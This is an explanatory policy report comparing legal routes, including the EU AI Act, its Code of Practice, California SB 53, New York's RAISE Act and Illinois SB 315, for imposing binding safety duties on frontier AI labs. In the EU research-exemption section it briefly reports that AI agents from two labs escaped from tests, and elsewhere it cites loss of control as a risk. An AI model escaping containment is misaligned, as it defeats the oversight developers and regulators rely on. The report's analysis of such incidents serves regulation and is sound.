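# EU Rules, US State and Federal Law, UK Law and International Agreements as Routes to Binding Duties on Frontier AI Developers

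## What is a binding duty on a frontier AI developer, and how can the routes be compared?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training one takes so many specialised chips that few companies can afford it. Since about 2023, governments have tried to impose duties on these companies, mainly because they worry that a capable enough model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks on its own, or escape its developer's control. Some of these attempts are now law, while others are bills, drafts or promises, and public debate often fails to distinguish between them.

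A binding duty is a legal obligation whose breach a public authority or court can penalise or correct. Five routes could create one: EU law, US state statutes, a US federal statute, a UK statute, and an international agreement that governments implement domestically.

### The leading labs and where they are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. SpaceXAI, probably the smallest of the five, had the equivalent of about 615,000. Elon Musk founded SpaceXAI as xAI and later merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, October 2026) reported that it would be renamed SpaceXSI. Older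 laws and studies therefore use earlier names for the company.

All five are American companies or belong to one. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park, so four of the five parent companies are in California. SpaceXSI is in Austin, Texas, with offices in Palo Alto and London. Google DeepMind runs its research from London, which gives Britain a foothold that its small share of the market would not. According to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had pulled ahead by August 2026, while Musk and Meta were spending heavily to catch up. A law that left out either OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore fail to cover much of frontier AI development.

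The nearest rivals are in China. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* lists DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba among the most notable. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability, with a Z.ai model leading the open-weight models.

A government can most easily question staff, inspect premises and collect fines where a company has people and property. The US federal government has this advantage with all five leading labs. California does too, though with SpaceXSI it depends on the company's Palo Alto office rather than a headquarters. None of the five has its headquarters in the EU, so the EU relies on its market instead. A company must accept EU rules if it wants European customers.

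### From a promise to an enforceable duty

AI developers made their best-known promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to a set of safety commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, and the official UK government page of the same title (2024) records later additions, which brought the total to 20. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. Each also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below them.

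That last pledge goes further than most of what legislators have since enacted. But the text calls the commitments voluntary, lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, and gives no authority the power to check compliance or punish breaches. Companies' record since then has been patchy. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks at a median of about 18 per cent and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Four developers had earlier agreed, at the 2023 Bletchley summit, to give government testers access before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* relayed an April 2024 report that three had yet to do so.

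Developers sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to vetted organisations because of its skill at finding software flaws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta for the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this as consistent with the Seoul pledge and adds that no authority could have compelled it. In June, however, the US government used export controls to block access to Mythos by people who were not US citizens. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, but they do not address whether a model is safe enough to release domestically.

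A statute can make a published promise enforceable. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty. The legislature's stated reason was that voluntary publication had become normal among the major developers but was neither consistent nor sufficient (AGORA's copy of the Act, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The company still chooses its thresholds and safeguards, and it may change them if it publishes the change with a justification. The vagueness of the voluntary frameworks therefore carries over into the law, and a company that promises less is harder to catch in breach.

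The legislature sets the content of an ordinary statutory duty. SB 53 also has some of these duties, such as a 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which developers cannot change. EU law mixes the two methods. The AI Act imposes broadly worded duties on providers of the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice details how a company can meet them. A developer that declines to sign the Code must still meet the Act's duties.

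A treaty binds states, and its duties reach a company only through national law. If a government promises other governments that it will license large training runs and then does nothing, the government is in breach, but the AI company is not. Not every text that leaders sign is a treaty. Ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration (reprinted in Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024) at the same summit where the companies made their pledges. It affirms a shared dedication to cooperation, and no court could enforce it.

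### The kinds of duty

Caroli and Mehta compared nine texts as they stood in mid-2026: six state laws and bills (including one failed bill), the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments, and a model law that Anthropic proposed. The duties at issue fall into eight kinds.

| Duty | What the developer has to do | Where CSIS found it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Set out how it finds and reduces severe risks, often with redactions | All nine texts |
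| Assess risk | Examine a model for dangerous capabilities | All nine |
| Mitigate risk | Apply safeguards against the dangers it finds | All nine |
| Secure model weights | Guard the numerical parameters that make up a trained model against theft | All but Anthropic's proposal |
| Report incidents | Tell an authority about serious events by a deadline | Most laws and bills, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days |
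| Protect whistleblowers | Let staff warn the authorities without retaliation | All but the Seoul commitments and New York's RAISE Act |
| Submit to audit | Let independent assessors examine its models or its compliance | Compulsory in Illinois's S.B. 315 and a Michigan bill; in the EU Code, with exceptions |
| Obey an order to stop | Withhold, withdraw or shut down a model | Full shutdown only in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed |

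Support falls towards the bottom of the table because leading labs already write frameworks and test their models, so a law requiring this adds little to what they do. An audit or a stop order gives someone else part of the decision. The last row needs care because a duty to build an off switch differs from a regulator's power to take a product off the market. The AI Act contains no off-switch duty, but it lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a model within the EU.

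### How each kind of law comes into force

An EU regulation starts as a proposal from the European Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member states' ministers, must then agree on one text. Council approval usually takes 55 per cent of the states, representing 65 per cent of the population. The regulation enters into force after publication and applies directly in every member state, without a national statute. Particular duties often start later. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026.

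In an American state, both chambers of the legislature pass a bill and the governor signs or vetoes it. California's SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, passed the Senate on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September, and was enacted on 29 September, according to FastDemocracy. The Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). CSIS gives January 2027, which is the Act's date for the state's first annual reports. A legislature can also amend an act after the governor signs it, as New York's did with the RAISE Act, signed in December 2025.

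A bill becomes a federal statute when the House and Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a party with a narrow majority cannot pass them alone. For many statutes, an agency must then write detailed rules. Discussion drafts and executive orders are not statutes. A discussion draft, such as the Great American AI Act that two members of the House released in June 2026, is circulated for comment before a bill is formally introduced. An executive order directs federal agencies under powers the president already has, and the next president can revoke it, as happened to the Biden administration's main AI order in January 2025.

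Governments negotiate and sign a treaty, and each then ratifies it under its own constitution. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify. The treaty enters into force once it has the number of ratifications it specifies, and only for the states that ratified it. Most countries would then need a domestic statute before any regulator could act against a company, so the treaty route usually ends with one of the national routes.

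### Four tests

Reach means how many of the leading labs a law covers, and which of their activities (training, internal use, release). The evidence is mostly in the laws' definitions. US texts usually cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, while the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. Caroli and Mehta, using Epoch AI's tracking data from May 2026, found three models above the US threshold, from xAI and OpenAI only, and concluded that the state laws would in practice cover just those two companies. That count is almost certainly too low. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done 10^26 operations in about five days. All five labs plainly had the means to cross the threshold, so the low count probably reflects how little developers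 disclose about training.

Durability is the likelihood that a duty stays in force, with its content intact, through elections, lawsuits, amendment and outside pressure. Pending lawsuits, expiry clauses and bills to repeal or delay a duty are evidence against its durability. The rank of the law also matters, because a federal statute can displace a state one, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which is evidence against the durability of any state AI statute, whatever its merits.

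Enforcement strength covers what an authority can learn, order and penalise, and whether it has the staff and the will to do so. Budgets, technical staff and actual cases are better evidence of it than statutory powers and maximum fines, which are easy to look up. The size of a fine relative to the developer's spending also matters. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every 15 minutes, so a fine of that size would deter only through publicity, if at all.

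Marginal tractability is how much one more unit of advocates' money or work would change a law or its application. It is the hardest of the four to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the extra effort. Signs of high tractability are an open decision with a date, a small number of undecided officials, and past cases in which advocates altered a text. Marginal tractability can be low even for a popular bill. The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Another campaign for votes in that chamber would have achieved nothing, but extra work could still have changed the bill's wording, which remained open.

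### Where the tests pull apart

California's experience shows how making a bill easier to pass can weaken it. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Its successor, SB 53, was weakened before it passed. One version required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final text dropped them. The California Legislature's analysis lists further late cuts: the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost whistleblower protection, and confidential summaries replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for models in internal use. Caroli and Mehta see bills being weakened in other states too, and suspect that SB 53, once passed, became the benchmark to which later bills were cut back.

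The pattern has exceptions. Illinois legislators approved S.B. 315 in 2026 with compulsory audits still in it, so a stronger duty can remain in a bill where there is enough political support.

A stronger law can also be less durable, because a company whose release schedule it threatens has good reason to pay for a lawsuit or lobby for a federal override. Wide reach adds to the risk, since a state that regulates conduct far outside its borders invites a constitutional challenge. Mild laws are also at risk. The Great American AI Act draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and SB 53's modest demands would not by themselves exempt it.

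## What does EU law require of the leading labs, and how far does it reach?

The EU's AI Act is a product law. Like EU rules on toys and lifts, it mainly regulates what companies supply on the European market. This is why the Act can bind labs in San Francisco, but it also limits how far the Act binds them. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments, changed the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current version.

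### How the Act binds a lab outside Europe

Article 2 covers every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Payment isn't required, so a free chatbot counts. The definition also sets no minimum number of customers, so a release to a few vetted European companies would probably be enough.

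Labs mostly sell products rather than bare models. Under the Act's preamble, a lab that builds its own model into a product it offers in the EU has also placed the model on the market. The rules for models would therefore apply to OpenAI even if it sold Europeans only ChatGPT.

Before placing a model on the EU market, a lab from outside the EU must appoint a representative established there. Under Article 54, the representative verifies that the lab has met its duties, keeps the technical file for ten years after release, and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. If the representative has reason to think the lab is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. This gives the Commission someone in Europe to question, but the representative cannot make the lab comply, so the Commission still depends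 on the lab's wish to keep selling in the EU.

### When a model counts as a systemic risk

The heavier duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities (European Commission, *Article 51*). The usual US threshold is ten times higher, and all five leading labs have the means to cross it, so their flagship models almost certainly qualify.

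The Commission may also designate a model that falls below the threshold, so efficient training does not guarantee that a lab will avoid designation. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. A lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof.

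EU rules also cover more kinds of harm. American frontier laws mostly apply to catastrophes, which they define by thresholds such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU rules extend to infrastructure disruption, violations of fundamental rights and environmental harm. According to CSIS, no US state law covers as broad a range of models, risks or harms.

### What Articles 53 to 55 demand

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Most of these duties have little to do with catastrophic risk. The documentation matters most, because it must cover how the lab trained and tested the model, and an investigator would probably ask for it first. Providers of open-source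 models do not have to prepare the documentation or inform other companies unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development;
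- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The duties in Article 55 are broad. They fit on half a page, contain no numbers, and require no licence, approval before release or public safety framework. California's SB 53 mainly holds a company to its own framework, but Article 55 requires a lab to mitigate the risk itself. A lab that fully followed its framework could therefore still be in breach if its safeguards were too weak for the risk. Whether this makes the EU duty stronger in practice depends on the Commission's ability to prove that a safeguard was inadequate, a hard technical question on which experts often disagree.

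The Act's duty to report serious incidents covers only harm that has already occurred: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. It does not clearly cover a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone. Under Article 87, the EU's general whistleblower directive protects staff who report a breach of the Act.

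### The Code of Practice and its legal status

Article 55 is so general that labs need guidance on how to satisfy it, which the Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is meant to provide. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns Article 55. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 55's four duties into ten commitments.

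Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a law firm's summary, explains that the Code itself creates no legally binding obligations. Its legal effect comes from Article 55(2), which lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that meets one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the regulator starts by assuming it has complied. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code gives the same presumption, but under the Act only harmonised standards do.

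Signing still brings advantages. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and it must consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine. A signatory that departs from the Code does not automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest evidence of compliance. A provider that does not sign has to show the Commission that it meets the same duties by other adequate means.

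The safety chapter adds much of the detail that the Act lacks. A signatory writes a safety framework and assesses at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. It also sets risk tiers and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. As in California, the company sets its own limits, but in the EU the AI Office receives the framework and can judge it against Article 55.

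Before a model goes on the market, the signatory must also send the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls this the most notable of the chapter's further commitments. The report gives the regulator information about each new model that it would otherwise have to request, but the lab need not wait for approval before release. The chapter also requires the lab to set a security goal specifying which attackers its defences should withstand, protect unreleased model parameters and take measures against insiders.

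The Code sets deadlines for incident reports. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a first report is due within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates are due every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days of that. The first report is due within two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted and within five days if model weights are stolen. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not cover the theft of model weights.

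Two of the commitments are limited. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. They must publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so the AI Office may receive much information that is never made public.

### Who has signed

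Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the Commission's list showed 21 signatories to the full Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. SpaceXAI, listed under its old name xAI, had signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta had not signed any part of the Code. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

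Four of the five leading labs have therefore accepted the chapter that matters most for severe risks. Meta is still bound by Article 55, but the Commission has less information about how the company complies and would have to assess its chosen method from scratch, which would take more time for both the AI Office and Meta. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list, although the Act covers any models they supply in the EU on the same terms.

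### Models that nobody offers in Europe

These duties do not cover a model that a lab never supplies in the EU, however dangerous the model is. But if another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the original lab normally counts as the model's provider under the Commission's 2025 guidelines. If the lab has clearly excluded the EU from the model's permitted distribution and use, the company selling the product takes on the duties instead.

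Use inside the lab is the harder case. A lab may use a new model for months to write code or do research before releasing anything, and some of the gravest risks, such as theft of the weights or loss of control, arise in that period. Recital 97 of the preamble exempts a provider's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) highlights this passage.

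The last part of the recital is better read as removing an exemption for models the Act already covers than as extending the Act to every systemic-risk model from the moment a lab starts using it. Article 2 requires that the provider place the model on the Union market, and EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, not to override them. The Act therefore probably does not apply to a California lab that uses a model only in California and never offers it in Europe.

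The European Commission treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that checks the answers of a chatbot sold in Europe might therefore count as placed on the market. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court has not yet settled whether such internal use counts.

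### The research exemption

The Act has two exemptions for research, but only one is much use to a commercial lab. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, so it is unlikely to cover a model that a company intends to sell. Article 2(8) is broader and excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models still in research, development or prototyping.

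Other parts of the Act suggest the opposite. Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from development, and the duty to notify the Commission can begin before a model finishes training. The guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from most of its data.

The best way to reconcile these provisions is probably to read the duties as starting when the lab places the model on the market, but also covering its earlier development. A lab that released a model would have to show that it had dealt properly with the risks of building it. If it abandoned the model before release, the Commission would have little to enforce. A practical weakness of this reading is that the Commission could penalise poor containment only after the dangerous period had passed.

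The dispute became a practical one in October 2026, when the Commission requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents escaped from tests. Lawyers quoted in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (Constantin, 2026) argue that the exemption puts such testing outside the law's reach.

### The later deadline for older models

Providers that first offer a model in the EU on or after 2 August 2025 must comply from the start. For models already on the market before that date, Article 111(3) gives them until 2 August 2027. This extra time matters less each month because the labs replace their models so quickly. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off.

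The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a lab could argue that a 2026 version built on an older base keeps the 2027 deadline. This argument will apply to fewer models as labs train new bases, and it will become irrelevant when the deadline passes in August 2027.

### Delay and withholding

A lab that dislikes the rules can launch elsewhere first or stay out of Europe. Companies have done both, though the known cases are weaker evidence about the AI Act than one might expect.

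When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it did not license multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people domiciled in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still use products that others built with them. Meta had first withheld such a model from Europe in 2024, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute at the time concerned privacy law and the use of Europeans' posts for training. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, but did not make it available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, saying it was still working on access there.

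Both launches came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so those duties cannot have forbidden either. Anticipation of the rules might have played a part, but privacy and platform law are at least as likely explanations.

In the most serious case of 2026, US export controls imposed in June on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models cut off European customers. Because the EU regulates labs through access to its market, another government that removes a model from that market also removes much of the EU's leverage over how the lab handles the model.

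Delaying a release in the EU costs the labs less than withdrawing from the market. A delay of a few weeks loses little revenue and gives lawyers time to finish the paperwork. Leaving permanently would give up a market of about 450 million people to rivals that accept the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the Code, which suggests that they find compliance cheaper than leaving. That could change if the Commission began to demand costly changes to models.

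### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to fine labs for breaking these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, according to its guidance for providers. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office. A national regulator can ask the Commission to act but cannot open its own case under these rules, so a lab cannot avoid enforcement by choosing a lenient member state.

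An investigation would normally follow these steps:

| Step | What the Commission may do | When it may do so |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Ask for the required documentation and any further information it needs | To assess whether the provider complies |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Ask for access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint outside experts | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
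| Request measures (Article 93) | Ask the provider to comply or reduce a risk | Risk reduction requires an evaluation that raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Restrict or remove the model (Article 93) | Ask the provider to limit its availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it | Where necessary and appropriate |
| Fine the provider (Article 101) | Impose up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If the provider broke the rules or refused a request, intentionally or negligently |

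Although these powers are called requests, a provider that refuses information, access or a measure risks a fine. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests access or measures. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. I expect many cases would end this way, since both sides would avoid years in court.

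Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 but, oddly, does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To demand better safeguards, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern. It could instead fine the provider for breaching Article 55, or use its separate power to restrict or withdraw the model. A lab's lawyers would contest a withdrawal made without an evaluation, so the evaluation is likely to be the most important step in a safety case, as well as the one that needs the most technical skill.

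Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The percentage cap exceeds the €15 million figure once a company's turnover passes €500 million. For a lab with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times the $1 million that SB 53 allows per violation. That is enough to matter to a board, although losing the European market would cost such a lab more.

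The omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI products. The Office now has exclusive authority over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For these systems, it can inspect business premises, order a company to preserve documents, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. It can use these powers to enforce the Act's rules for AI systems, such as its bans on certain practices and its transparency requirements. The articles on general-purpose models contain no comparable inspection power. Officials may therefore be able to enter an office to check a chatbot's compliance but still have to request access to the model behind it.

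By 6 December 2026 the Commission had used only the mildest of its powers over models. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### Who would do the work

The Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 people in 2025, but not all of them supervise frontier labs. The office also funds research, promotes the use of AI and coordinates policy, and only some of its units work on compliance and safety. Each of the large labs employs thousands of people and knows its own models far better than any outsider can.

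The Act gives the AI Office some outside help. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models, and the scientific panel can alert it to dangers its staff have missed. Companies that build on a model can lodge complaints against its provider. Signatories' Model Reports also supply basic facts that the office would otherwise have to gather. But the omnibus gave the office many more AI systems to oversee, including those built into the biggest online platforms and search engines. The Act gives the Commission until August 2028 to report on whether the office needs more powers and resources.

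Staffing is therefore the weakest part of the EU's enforcement. The Commission can probably run one or two serious investigations at a time, but it would struggle to evaluate every new frontier model thoroughly, given how often the labs release them.

### How hard the duties are to remove

Only the Commission can propose repealing an EU regulation, and Parliament and Council must both agree, as they must to pass one. A change of government in one member state, even a large one, is therefore not enough to repeal the Act. Unlike a US state law, which Congress can override, the Act is not subject to a higher legislature. The short period in which companies could challenge it directly in court has also passed, though a lab appealing a fine could still argue that the underlying rule was unlawful.

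Amendment is easier, as the omnibus showed. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. The Council of the EU records that Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and the final regulation is dated 8 July, less than eight months after the proposal. The omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

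The omnibus left the duties for frontier models almost unchanged. The 10^25 presumption remains, and the Commission's power to fine still starts in August 2026. A copy of *Article 55* checked against the official consolidated text shows no change since its adoption. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models, but the duties for those models began on schedule a month later. When the European Commission proposed the omnibus, it pointed out that these duties already applied, and rules that companies have started to follow are usually harder to suspend than rules that have not yet begun.

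Some of these requirements could change without a new law. The Commission can alter the compute threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. Raising the threshold would exempt smaller developers first, and it would have to rise a long way to exempt any of the five leading labs. The Code is more open to change. The AI Office can encourage its revision, and a harmonised standard will eventually take over its role. If the standard required less than the Code, a lab that followed it would still have the presumption of conformity, so the duties would weaken in practice without any change to Article 55.

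### Pressure from Washington

The US government has treated European digital rules as a trade issue. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. That April, the US mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice. In August, days after the EU and the United States published a joint statement on trade, Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export limits against countries with digital taxes or rules.

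The pressure continued through the autumn. In November Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI.

Most of these threats concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms, and fewer concerned frontier AI. The Commission published the Code despite the American objection, and the omnibus kept Article 55, which Washington wanted repealed. It is hard to tell how much the threats contributed to the delays in the rules for high-risk systems, because European companies and several member states wanted those delays too.

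Tariff threats could affect enforcement of the Act more than its text. The Act allows the Commission to fine a lab or restrict a model but almost never requires it to. A commissioner who fears tariffs on European cars or steel can prolong an investigation, accept modest commitments or choose a small fine, all without a parliamentary vote. All five leading labs are American, so every major case carries this risk. The risk also makes settling a case quietly through dialogue more attractive to the Commission than issuing a public decision against a lab.

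## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a statute for frontier developers, but only California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois's heaviest duties do not start until 2028. The three laws share most of their wording. They apply once a developer starts training a large enough model, so they cover the months of internal use before release, which EU law may not cover.

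### From signature to effect

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents the law as a way to protect the public without holding back the industry.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that legislators would change it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the promised amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026. It repeals the original article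 and substitutes one modelled on California's law. The June 2025 version, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, will therefore never take effect.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), company disclosures and whistleblower protection start in January 2027, and safety frameworks and audits start in January 2028. The Act gives no later date for incident reports or for the reports that accompany new models, so those duties should also start in January 2027.

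| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; rewritten 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year |
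| Safety framework | Large developers must publish and follow one | Same, described "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Transparency report | By the release of each new model | By the release of each new model | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
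| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff; anonymous internal channel | No provision | Protection for safety staff; anonymous internal channel |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
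| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
| Rulemaking power | Only to accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules | Broad | None stated |

### Which companies the laws cover

Under all three laws, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a model above the usual US threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a lab cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All five leading labs meet that test, SpaceXAI with the help of SpaceX's revenue.

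Smaller frontier developers have some duties but face almost no penalty for ignoring them. For example, a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but not yet sold anything would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model it released. The attorney general could not fine it under these laws for failing to do so, because the penalty clauses apply only to large developers.

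New York's Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A model that a lab trained in Texas and used only in its San Francisco office would fall under California's law but not New York's.

### A company's own rules as law

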